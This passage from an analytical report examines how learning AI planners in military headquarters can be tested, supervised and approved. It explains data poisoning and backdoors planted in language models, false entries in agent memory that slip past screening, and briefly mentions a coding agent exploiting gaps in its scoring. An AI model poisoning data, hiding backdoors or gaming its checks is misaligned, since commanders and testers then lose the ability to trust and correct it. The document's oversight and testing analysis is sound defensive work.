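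Sending the same update to every headquarters prevents disagreement but lets one mistake reach them all. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault. Ten headquarters that train their own updates would almost never all fail at once, but if all ten install the same update, they would fail together 5% of the time. Goemans and colleagues describe a similar risk across society if one or a few AI models become so dominant that their subtle flaws appear everywhere.

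Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects internet traffic, described such a failure in detail. It uses a machine learning model to recognise automated visitors, and every few minutes it sends all its machines a new list of the traits the model checks. On 18 November 2025, a change in database permissions filled the list with duplicates, so it grew from about 60 entries to more than the 200 the software could accept.

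Cloudflare's newer software crashed, while its older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block automated visitors would therefore have blocked many real people. At first good and bad lists alternated, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Restoring most traffic took about three hours. Although the list held settings rather than learned parameters, a faulty update to a planner could spread in the same way. A planner that kept running with wrong scores could do more harm than one that crashed, because the staff might go on using it.

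Cloudflare distributes the list quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly, which is also the main reason to want a planner that learns. After the failure, it began working to check its own files as strictly as users' files and to add more emergency switches. A force could also give each update to one headquarters first, but that delays the update for the others, and the first headquarters might not meet the rare situation where the fault appears.

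### When the opponent chooses the data

An opponent who knows that a planner learns can cause such errors on purpose. In the table above, 40 uneventful flights lower the estimated loss rate to 2%. The opponent may have let those aircraft pass so that the force would send something more valuable along the same route.

The estimate assumes that every flight has the same unknown chance of loss, so a run of safe flights is evidence that the chance is low. That assumption fails when an opponent decides when to shoot, because its decision can depend on what it wants the planner to believe. Safe flights then show only that the opponent held its fire, which is weak evidence of what it will do next.

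A staff can allow for this by giving deception a probability of its own. Suppose that it starts with a 95% probability that the route is ordinary, with a 2% loss rate, and a 5% probability that the opponent is holding fire for an ambush. Forty safe flights in a row have a 45% chance on the ordinary route (0.98⁴⁰) and are certain if the opponent is waiting. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an ambush after those flights is

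0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.446) ≈ 11%

So the flights that lowered the estimated loss rate to 2% have also doubled the probability of an ambush. Under these assumptions, more safe flights would further increase the risk of an ambush.

The opponent also loses something by holding fire. If its launchers have a 30% chance of hitting each aircraft, it gives up about 12 hits by letting 40 pass. That loss is large if the aircraft are bombers but small if they are cheap drones. A staff should therefore be most suspicious when a route has been safe for cheap aircraft and the next flight will carry troops.

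Kapusta and colleagues name deliberately deceptive data as a threat to military decision aids. In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2's earlier restraint similarly misled Gemini 3 Flash, though there is no evidence that GPT-5.2 planned this.

One defence is to limit how far flights alone can lower the estimate. The planner might keep it at 5% or above until photographs show that the launchers have left. The limit would make the planner avoid some safe routes, and the opponent may also be able to hide its launchers from the cameras.

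Data poisoning means deliberately supplying misleading data so that a model learns something false. Holding fire can therefore be data poisoning, even though every record of the 40 flights is accurate. Tampering with stored data, by contrast, makes the records false. If an intruder deleted a loss from the database, comparing the database with the crews' own reports could reveal the deletion. That comparison would not reveal the ambush, and better protection for the database would not prevent it.

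### False entries in training data and memory

A few harmful records can corrupt a model even when its training set is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted backdoors in them, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Planting a backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents even though the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. The models were small by current standards and had no connection with military planning, but the result is a reason not to trust battlefield data merely because there are millions of records.

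A false entry in stored memory can affect a plan as soon as the system retrieves it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to an AI agent's memory until they made up 1.2% of the stored material. The agent's accuracy on a standard test of long-term memory fell from 85% to 30%. Software that screens the text of new entries rejected none of the 360 false ones, even though it detects 83% of hidden instructions. Hidden instructions look unlike ordinary text, but a false report that a bridge is intact looks exactly like a true one and can be identified only with outside knowledge, such as a photograph of the bridge.

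Judging an entry by its source works better than judging it by its wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that software that judges only the text can place high trust in false entries that sound confident. Its defence scores the source and the content separately and uses the lower score. If a message's content scores 90% but its source scores 30%, the planner gives the message 30%. The low score stays with the information when another program summarises or forwards it.

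But important information can come from doubtful sources. Karunanidhi tested a method that ranks memories by relevance and source. At its original setting, the preference for trusted sources had no detectable effect. A stronger preference raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most entries from untrusted sources were harmless. In another test, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the method excluded all the useful evidence and accuracy fell to 4%. A headquarters would face the same problem with an intercepted message or a tip from a stranger. Karunanidhi suggests replacing the lower ranking for untrusted entries with a limit on how much of the retrieved material they may make up, but has not built this version.

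Knowing the source does not help against an opponent who holds fire, because the reports of safe flights come from the force's own crews.

These defences also have a drawback when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four of them on ordinary conversations and detected no loss of accuracy, although a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. A filter that checked memories before the agent used them withheld at least one memory on 15% of questions. An audit of a sample of 50 removals found a good reason for only two. Losing one entry may not matter if several others contain the same fact, but a planner might have only one report of a new tactic.

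A staff could avoid some of this by storing less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely improves agents' performance on long tasks but leaves them more exposed to poisoning. A planner that stores only what two independent sources have confirmed would be harder to mislead but slower to react to a real change.

### The risk of not learning

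Keeping a model fixed is not always safer than letting it learn. Behdin and colleagues see risks in fixed policies, and these risks grow in war because an opponent can study how the planner behaves. If a fixed planner has two valleys to choose from and always routes flights through the same one, an opponent with a single launcher can wait there for every flight. The defenders that Huang and colleagues trained to predict aircraft movements gained this kind of advantage over fixed plans on average, but only in simulation. No public case appears to show an opponent doing this to a fielded planning model.

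A fixed model can still be unpredictable. If it chose between the valleys at random, its aircraft would meet the launcher only half the time, however long the opponent watched. A planner that learns can also be predictable, for example if it always avoids the valley where it last lost an aircraft.

Whether a learning model does better than a fixed one depends on how fast conditions change and how quickly the staff notices a bad update. Suppose a fixed model's success rate falls by half a percentage point a week. A learning model keeps up with the changes, but each week it has a 5% chance of a bad update that lowers its success rate by 30 points until the staff notices. If the staff notices after one week, bad updates lower the learning model's success rate by about 1.4 points on average, and it overtakes the fixed model in the third week. If the staff takes four weeks, the average reduction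 is 5 points, and the fixed model stays ahead for ten weeks.

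## Supervising a planner whose behaviour changes

A learning planner's worth can depend on how quickly staff notice a bad update, and people sometimes don't notice an update at all. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people matched Civil War portraits using facial recognition software that switched at random between an old and a new model. The old model returned an average of 378 candidates per portrait and the new one 20, yet participants were right about whether the model had changed only 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there was one and 62% where there was none. The portraits usually differed from one trial to the next, which may have hidden the change of model. A planning staff has the same difficulty because the problems it works on differ from day to day.

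A commander who approves a plan has to answer for it even if the planning software has changed since the last exercise. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describe how human subordinates routinely restate the mission and the commander's intent, then explain in detail how they will carry it out, so that misunderstandings come to light before the operation. They warn that when AI changes its behaviour by learning, a team finds it harder to keep an accurate picture of what each member can do. They want interfaces to show changes in the software's capabilities, behaviour and possible biases.

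A commander whose planner has changed would need to know at least which version produced the plan, what data changed the planner, which problems it now handles worse, and whether the staff can go back to the old version. None of this requires the commander to understand the model's parameters.

### Plans, updates and limits

A commander can approve a plan, a software update, or the limits within which the software may update itself. The port example shows how much each approval covers.

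| What the commander approves | Illustrative decision | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Send six aircraft after the launchers tonight | One operation |
| An update | Use the version that expects launchers to leave after five minutes | Every plan until the next update |
| Limits on updates | Let the software move that forecast by up to five minutes a day, between 3 and 30 minutes | Every update within the limits |

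Approving a single plan does not establish that the update behind it is sound, since a version that plans launcher hunts well may have become worse at rescues. A commander who approves the update accepts plans that nobody has seen yet, and one who only sets limits accepts unseen updates as well. Approving updates or setting limits takes fewer decisions and so less work, but each mistake affects more plans.

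Limits also slow down correct learning. If launchers really start leaving after five minutes instead of twenty, the forecast in the table takes three days to catch up. In return, one false report can shift the forecast by five minutes at most. Such a limit is easy to write for a single forecast, but harder for a large model, because a cap on how much each parameter can change gives little indication of how much the model's plans can change. The limits would have to apply to the model's behaviour instead, for example by confining updates to certain tasks.

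### How a better model can make a worse team

Staff who use a tool for long enough learn where it fails. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 estimates of risk, and is right about all 800 near fixed missile sites and wrong about all 200 near mobile launchers. Officers who have noticed this accept the estimates near fixed sites and work out the others by hand. An update then raises the number of correct estimates from 800 to 850, with 700 near fixed sites and 150 near mobile launchers. Officers who keep to their habit now accept 100 wrong estimates, where they used to accept none. They gain nothing from the 150 correct estimates near mobile launchers, because they still work those out by hand.

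Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a score for this problem:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The update above scores 700/800, or 0.875. An update that kept all 800 correct answers and added 50 would be just as accurate but score 1.

They tested the effect with a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant gave advice that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares.

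After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better than before when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it moved the errors to different objects, they did worse than they would have with the old assistant, because players had to learn its weaknesses again.

Ordinary retraining can cause this without anyone intending it. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The later versions were better in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A remedy is to change what training minimises:

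L_c = L + λ_c × D

L is the usual loss, and D is the new model's loss on only those cases the old model got right. A larger λ_c penalises new errors more heavily. Developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility clearly reduced accuracy.

These were small models from 2019. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted the penalty to each user and achieved a better trade-off on average, though the gains varied widely. In a headquarters, such personalization could give two officers on different shifts planners that behave differently. Mohanty and colleagues' more recent experiment also found that people gained little from a much better model. On its own, the new model found 76% of true matches, compared with 54% for the old one. People using the new model identified 63% of the matches it showed them, compared with 56% for people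 using the old one, and their choices were no more precise.

A planner's compatibility score has to be calculated from current cases. If fuel lorries no longer signal a launch, a model that keeps its old answers about lorries will be consistent with its earlier version but wrong. The frequency of updates also matters, because an officer needs time to learn where the planner fails. An officer who reviews one plan a day from a planner that fails one time in ten will see only 1.4 failures in two weeks, on average. If an update arrives every two weeks and changes which cases the planner gets wrong, the officer will hardly ever know where to expect failures.

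### Judging an update before accepting it

Telling staff about an update and asking them to approve it is not enough if they cannot tell whether it helped. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat's *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), 280 people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, and the software used their corrections to select a new version. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse, and most saw the old and new versions side by side before choosing one.

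Participants made the right choice on only 42% of harmful updates when the demonstration replayed the scene they had just corrected, but were right 73% of the time when it used a scene where the two versions' scores differed most. They found both kinds of demonstration about equally satisfying, so staff satisfaction with a display is poor evidence that it works.

A headquarters could run the old and updated versions of its planner on stored situations and show officers the situations where the plans differ most. The experimenters used an exact score to pick their scenes, whereas a staff would have to judge which plan was better, and the participants were not experts in the task. Still, the result is a good reason not to approve an update merely because it fixes the case that prompted it.

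### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion means rejecting the machine's advice when it deserves trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

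In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. Cadets were less than half as likely to do so, Defense One (2026) reported. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%, and people who recognise the aircraft have less reason to follow bad advice. The groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Officers facing unfamiliar problems, as in the DASH-3 planning experiment, might be more easily misled.

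Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training. That is sensible if the description fits the version in use, but if a planner has learned since its tests, the description encourages trust that the tests no longer justify. A long run of good plans can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Staff may therefore be least watchful when a reliable planner receives its first bad update.

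Military users can also trust software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the software's advice reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful assessments.

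The two studies do not contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of decision. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a question of fact, whereas an officer may have good moral reasons to reject a strike that software recommends. Neither study covered whole plans or a tool that changed between uses, so the size of either bias in a headquarters with a learning planner is unknown.

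### Joint after-action reviews

In an after-action review, a unit works out what happened in an exercise or operation and why. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) propose that people and machines hold these reviews together, and that trained leaders use them to control when planning software learns and from which inputs. The system they imagine could learn from almost every exchange with its users, but they accept that some exchanges would teach it bad or unstable behaviour.

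They illustrate the idea with a fictional Lieutenant Colonel Mostert, whose unit met enemy jamming earlier than expected. Mostert's team replays the five minutes around the start of the jamming, using data from every unit and sensor. The software shows that, by existing estimates, the enemy could not have jammed the unit from its known positions. One group asks intelligence officers to revise those estimates for both the staff and the software. Another looks for anomalies and finds three abandoned cars that were giving off a radio signal two minutes before the jamming, then six similar cases elsewhere. Mostert starts planning a mission to investigate.

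The example also shows how a planner can learn the wrong lesson from a review. The enemy may have a longer-range jammer, or the cars may have been part of the jamming system. A planner that learned the first explanation would keep aircraft farther from every known jammer and ignore parked cars. The reviewers could safely store the time and place of the jamming at once, but should treat the explanation as provisional until the investigation ends.

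People may blame the wrong cause even when they have plenty of data. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this problem with a game in which people worked with several AI agents and learned the results late. A headquarters with several planning agents and slow damage reports would face similar conditions.

Reviewers' time is a harder constraint. If a force flies an illustrative 1,000 missions a day and 5% of them end unexpectedly, reviewing each of those 50 for twenty minutes takes almost 17 hours. Reviewing only the losses would save time but distort what the planner learns. For example, the route planner avoids any route with an estimated loss rate above 15%. After one loss in 40 flights, its estimate is (1 + 1)/(10 + 40), or 4%. If reviewers passed on only the lost flight, the estimate would be (1 + 1)/(10 + 1),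 or 18%, and the planner would abandon the route. A workable division would be to add routine counts automatically, within set limits, and have reviewers concentrate on new explanations and changes to what the planner treats as a success.

McDowell and colleagues expect shared memory to help when staff rotate, because the software would keep lessons that now leave with the officers who learned them. But new officers would inherit those lessons without knowing why the software had learned them or where it tends to fail. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer to record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. A log of each review, including rejected lessons, would give new officers a starting point for understanding the software. McDowell and colleagues describe a vision and report no trial of the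 reviews, so the work they would take and their effect on later plans remain unmeasured.

### Whether human review can keep pace

Lacey (2026) would regard even a well-run review as too slow. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey argues that after 2030 AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. The argument assumes that AI will match or beat people at every cognitive task, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest, and that it will improve itself without human involvement. An opponent whose software learned and acted in minutes could change its tactics several times while a staff discussed the first change.

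Some writers think faster software makes human judgement more important. *Prediction and Judgment* argues that cheaper machine prediction raises the value of the good data and clear judgement it depends on. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* adds that military problems are often ambiguous and reliable data is often scarce, so people still have to choose which predictions to make and which decisions to take. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants human decisions to remain primary and proposes compulsory pauses for reflection in planning exercises to counter automation bias. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, favour faster, AI-supported command but repeat a warning that too much trust in AI could leave it effectively in command.

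A headquarters needs to examine only the few plans it might use, which weakens the argument that checking takes too long. That argument is strongest against checking every proposal, since tools like those in the DASH-2 experiment write plans far faster than an officer can check them. Faster drafting also leaves the rest of the work to be done. Three officers wrote for the Modern War Institute that, at an Army training centre in Louisiana, an AI tool drafted their brigade's order in thirty minutes from a transcript of the staff's discussion, but each complete order took about 23 hours.

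Reviewing each update slows a fast update cycle proportionally more than a slow one. A six-hour review adds 5% to a five-day cycle but lengthens a two-hour cycle to eight hours. Where conditions change within hours, or missiles arrive within minutes, the commander may have to set limits beforehand and let the software act inside them.

Those limits can matter more than the time spent on each case. Lacey repeats reports that Israel's Lavender system identified targets in Gaza so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected confidence levels commanders had already agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before the software proposed any target.

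Faster planning does not determine how much risk an objective is worth. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of keeping the port open and would lose four aircraft on average, while another has a 75% chance and would lose one. Better software can make those estimates more accurate, but the choice depends on how much the commander needs the port. Software can also learn to predict that choice, which creates a less obvious danger. If a commander accepts heavy losses for three days to get a convoy unloaded, a planner that learns from approvals may keep proposing plans with heavy losses after the convoy has left. The limits on updates should therefore put acceptable losses in g, the objective and constraints, so that only the commander can change them.

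## Testing and approving a system that changes after approval

A test result describes only the version tested. An update to a planner's parameters or stored experience can change its plans for any problem, including problems the old version always solved. Testers can examine a fixed model once and then watch for changes in the conditions around it. If the model learns, they must also work out after each update how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

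### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose testers want to show that a planner produces a dangerous plan, such as one that sends tankers within range of enemy missiles, less than once in 1,000 tries. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

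To bring the bound down to 0.001, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If a failure occurs, they need more.

| Failures seen | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A headquarters that tested its planner only on the daily air tasking order would need more than eight years for 3,000 trials. A simulator might run them overnight, but the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers might make 3,000 cases by writing 100 scenarios and varying each one 30 times. If the planner always passes or fails all the variants of a scenario together, they have only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

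Repeated updates weaken the assurance further. A version that produces dangerous plans at exactly the limit of 1 in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If a force tests 20 harmful updates over the life of a planner, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

How soon this happens depends on the pace of updates. If one update in ten is harmful, 200 releases will include about 20 harmful ones. Reaching 200 releases takes almost four years at one a week, but only six weeks at one every five hours, a pace Cursor sometimes reaches with its coding agent.

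To keep the overall risk at 5%, testers would have to cut each harmful update's chance of passing to about 0.26%, which takes roughly 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. Doubling the number of simulated trials is feasible, but finding enough new cases is harder. New cases are needed because a developer who resubmits a bad update 20 times against the same cases has the same 64% chance of eventually getting it through. Testers therefore need to hide some cases, add new ones and count the attempts.

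### When old evidence still applies

Testers do not have to start again after every update. Where the old and new versions give the same plan, the new one can fail only if the old one would have failed too. So

F_new ≤ F_old + d × r

F is the failure rate, d is the share of situations in which the two versions give different plans, and r is the share of those situations in which the new version's plan fails.

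Suppose earlier tests showed that the old version's failure rate, F_old, is below 0.001, and an update changes 5% of the plans. If testers judge 150 of the changed plans and find no failures, the failure rate among changed plans, r, is probably below 2%. The new version's failure rate is then below 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.002. Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so testers can have at least 90% confidence in both together. A computer has to run both versions on about 3,000 situations to find the 150 changed plans, but people or simulators judge only those 150. The reduction in judging shrinks as updates get larger. An update that changed 80% of the plans would need about 2,400 judgements to give the same assurance.

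Comparing versions of a planner in this way requires each version to produce the same plan whenever it gets the same input. Jensen and colleagues found that language models often do not, so two runs of one version may differ almost as often as runs of the old and new versions. Testers can sometimes remove this randomness by fixing the software's random choices, provided that the headquarters then uses the planner with the same setting.

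Test evidence also remains valid when an update cannot change the part of the system that testers examined. If engineers train a small add-on for launcher hunts and the software loads it only for those hunts, the old results for rescue missions still apply. But evidence can become outdated without any update, for example if an opponent puts its launchers on trucks after tests against fixed sites.

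### From the first test to full release

Suppose engineers have retrained the port planner to expect launchers to leave five minutes after firing instead of twenty. They first run regression tests, which check that an updated system still does what the previous version did correctly. These should cover rescues, tanker schedules and every other vital function, each with its own pass mark. But some old answers should change. A stored case in which aircraft had fifteen minutes to reach a launcher now has a different right answer, and testers have to retire it or the updated system will be marked wrong for a correct answer. They should record the reason, because a developer under pressure could also retire cases that reveal a real fault.

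Next, the staff can run the update in shadow mode. The new version receives the same live information as the old one, and its plans are recorded but not acted on. This exposes crashes, impossible plans and differences from the old version under current conditions. It also tests forecasts properly, because the staff can score both versions against every launcher departure they observe. It cannot show whether a different plan would have worked, because the force carried out the old version's plan.

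In a limited release, one headquarters uses the update and sees real outcomes, perhaps only for decisions where a mistake would do little harm. If, for example, a fault affects 1% of plans and the headquarters produces 20 plans a day, the staff has a 63% chance of encountering the fault within five days and a 95% chance within fifteen. Fifteen days is too long when conditions last only two weeks, because testing and release are part of the update cycle.

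Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The staff needs a saved copy of that version's parameters, memory and settings, and a rule agreed in advance for when to switch. Because a headquarters works on several air tasking orders at once, a version that was wrong for two days may have shaped orders that units have already received. Even after a quick rollback, officers have to find and check those orders and look for false lessons that the faulty version saved to memory.

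### Limits outside the learned part

Another safeguard is a separate program that checks each plan and does not learn. If c(p) is 1 for a permitted plan and 0 for any other, the software issues

p if c(p) = 1, and a fallback plan if c(p) = 0

The check might require at least six aircraft to stay near the port, a fuel reserve in every tanker and no strikes inside a protected zone. Because the check does not depend on the planner's parameters, its guarantees hold after every update, and testers don't have to retest it. A small program of this kind also suits formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends formal methods as a supplement to physical tests and includes an architecture for runtime assurance, which means checking a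 system while it runs.

The fallback must be reliable too. It could be a plan from the last approved version or from a simple method such as RAND's two-second heuristic, provided the plan also passes the check.

A check is only as reliable as its facts and rules. If the map omits a hospital, the program will permit a strike on it. A bad plan can also satisfy every rule. A planner that learns from what the check accepts might find gaps in the rules, much as Cursor's coding agent found gaps in its scoring. When a commander changes a limit, somebody has to test that change too.

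### Approval in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that reads scans or monitors patients. Since 2022, U.S. law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, manufacturers should also state in the plan whether people or software will apply each change and whether the change will be the same on every device.

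| Part of the plan | Illustrative medical device | Illustrative port planner |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain on images from newer scanners | Move the departure forecast between 3 and 30 minutes |
| Method | Set the data, tests and pass marks beforehand | Require ten departures that two sensors confirmed, then run the regression tests |
| Benefits and risks | Better detection, but possibly more false alarms | Faster launcher hunts, but possibly fewer aircraft near the port |

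For one forecast, testers can try all 28 whole-minute settings from 3 to 30 before release. Each added quantity multiplies the number of combinations, so approval in advance suits a few adjustable numbers better than a whole model. For a large model, the plan would mostly have to govern the update process by specifying which data may train the model, which tests a new version must pass and what size of change requires a fresh review.

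The comparison with medicine has limits. Launcher crews, unlike diseases, can deliberately act outside a system's approved range. If they learned of the 30-minute limit, they could wait an hour before leaving. Hospitals also collect many more comparable results than a headquarters does. The medical regulator is separate from the manufacturer and the hospital, whereas a defence department often pays for, tests and uses the same system.

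### What U.S. rules require after a change

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main U.S. rule on autonomy in weapons. The current version, in force since January 2023, does not forbid a weapon to learn during operations. After initial operational testing, however, every further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The military services must also watch for changes in the design or the operational environment that call for more tests, so a weapon may need retesting if an opponent adopts new tactics or equipment.

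The directive calls for additional tests of each new or revised "operating state" when the Pentagon's director of operational testing orders them. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A model's parameters form a vector, so under a literal reading, every step of online learning could create a new operating state. The term more naturally covers modes such as searching, tracking and firing, since the directive also refers to transitions between states. Under this narrower reading, an update that changed which vehicles a weapon recognised, without adding a mode, would need the general safety check but not the additional tests.

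Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved system and fall outside the scope of that approval. The directive gives no threshold for "substantially", but the comparison is with the approved system, not the latest update. If each of 20 updates changed 2% of a weapon's decisions, each might look minor, but together they could change up to 40% of the approved system's decisions.

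The rules require testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Before fielding, officials must also see evidence that this can be done fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum dates from 5 June 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, so the deadline fell in early September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. Definitions may be part of the difficulty. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that nobody could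 agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but favoured updating the existing definitions over rewriting them completely.

### Whether a planning tool counts as a weapon

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that schedules tankers or drafts an air tasking order therefore seems to fall outside the directive, even though its mistakes can lead to deaths.

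Targeting software is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator, rank selected targets or time a shot, as long as the operator still selects the targets. A program in a missile battery's fire-control system that ranks enemy launchers would count. If the same program ran in a headquarters and sent its list to the battery, it might not count, although the battery could fire at the same launchers in the same order. Maven, which sends approved targets to artillery units, is close to that boundary.

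CSIS proposes treating the software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Updates to targeting tools would then need the directive's tests and legal reviews. But a broad definition could also bring in weather forecasts and fuel estimates, since they influence where weapons land. A narrower rule could require a weapons review only for updates that change which people or objects the software nominates for attack. A new way of recognising launchers would need a review under that rule, but a better fuel estimate usually would not.

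If the system were classified as a semi-autonomous weapon, it would still not need the senior review, which applies only to certain autonomous weapons. It would, however, have to undergo realistic tests against an adaptive opponent, which few of the planning trials so far have included.

### Test data and tools outside the weapons directive

A planner that is not a weapon can still come under the Pentagon's test rules for AI. Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled systems that the department buys, including software tools. It separates four sets of data:

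- training data, from which the model learns
- validation data, which developers use to adjust the training
- test data, which developers and testers share
- independent test data, which testers withhold from developers

The independent set must not share any cases with the other three sets. It should include unfamiliar conditions, account for false or erroneous inputs, and grow over time. This makes it harder for a developer to tune a planner to the test cases. Testers still give away information when they repeatedly tell a developer which versions passed, so they also need to replace some cases.

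Test plans must state when, how and how often models train, whether they train during the tests, and which regression tests follow. They must also identify which parts of the system's performance are changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests. Because training on the same data can produce a different model each time, testers cannot assume that results from one training run apply to the next, even if the engineers changed nothing.

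The manual also requires support for monitoring after fielding, detecting changes in the data, and returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Tests must include data poisoning, which the manual defines as an attack that manipulates the data used in training, validation or testing. This definition may not cover an opponent that misleads a planner by holding its fire, since that opponent never touches the data, but a test team could still include the tactic.

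These provisions would suit a learning planner well, but the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department intends to add both when their test procedures mature. A planner built around a language model, such as Thunderforge, therefore seems to fall outside the manual. It also seems to fall outside the weapons directive, because it is not a weapon, but general test rules still apply.

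The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook gives test teams non-binding advice. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and small changes in input can alter them. Rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalise from a test. The guidebook treats AI that follows rules written by people as ordinary software, so a solver like RAND's needs no special test methods. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

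The most widely applicable rules are in the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026. The Department of Defense had adopted this second name under a September 2025 executive order, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The instruction covers software throughout its life, except for research and prototypes not yet in operational use. It treats software as never finished and testing as a continuous activity rather than a final check. For each AI capability, the military services and agencies must set measurable benchmarks, check that the software meets them before deployment, and keep monitoring them in use. Software must also have ways to roll back or recover.

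The instruction calls for automated feedback to developers, users and testers "with every code change". But a learning planner can change its behaviour without a code change, because training alters only its parameters and saving a case alters only its memory. If engineers set the tests to run only when code changes, a planner could learn for months without triggering them. They can avoid this by treating each new set of parameters, and each sizeable addition to memory, as a new release.

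The rules for human review have a similar gap. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, as part of a wider demand that developers remain accountable. The surrounding rules concern code, scripts and automated tests that an AI tool writes. They were not written for a planner's learned parameters, though an update to those parameters can affect safety just as much.

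Purchasing rules also matter, because the contract determines whether testers can see a supplier's training data and earlier versions. The manual asks testers to help write this access into contracts. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) uses scenarios to test whether the department's software purchasing route can handle changing data and models.

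### Compliance and a change of supplier

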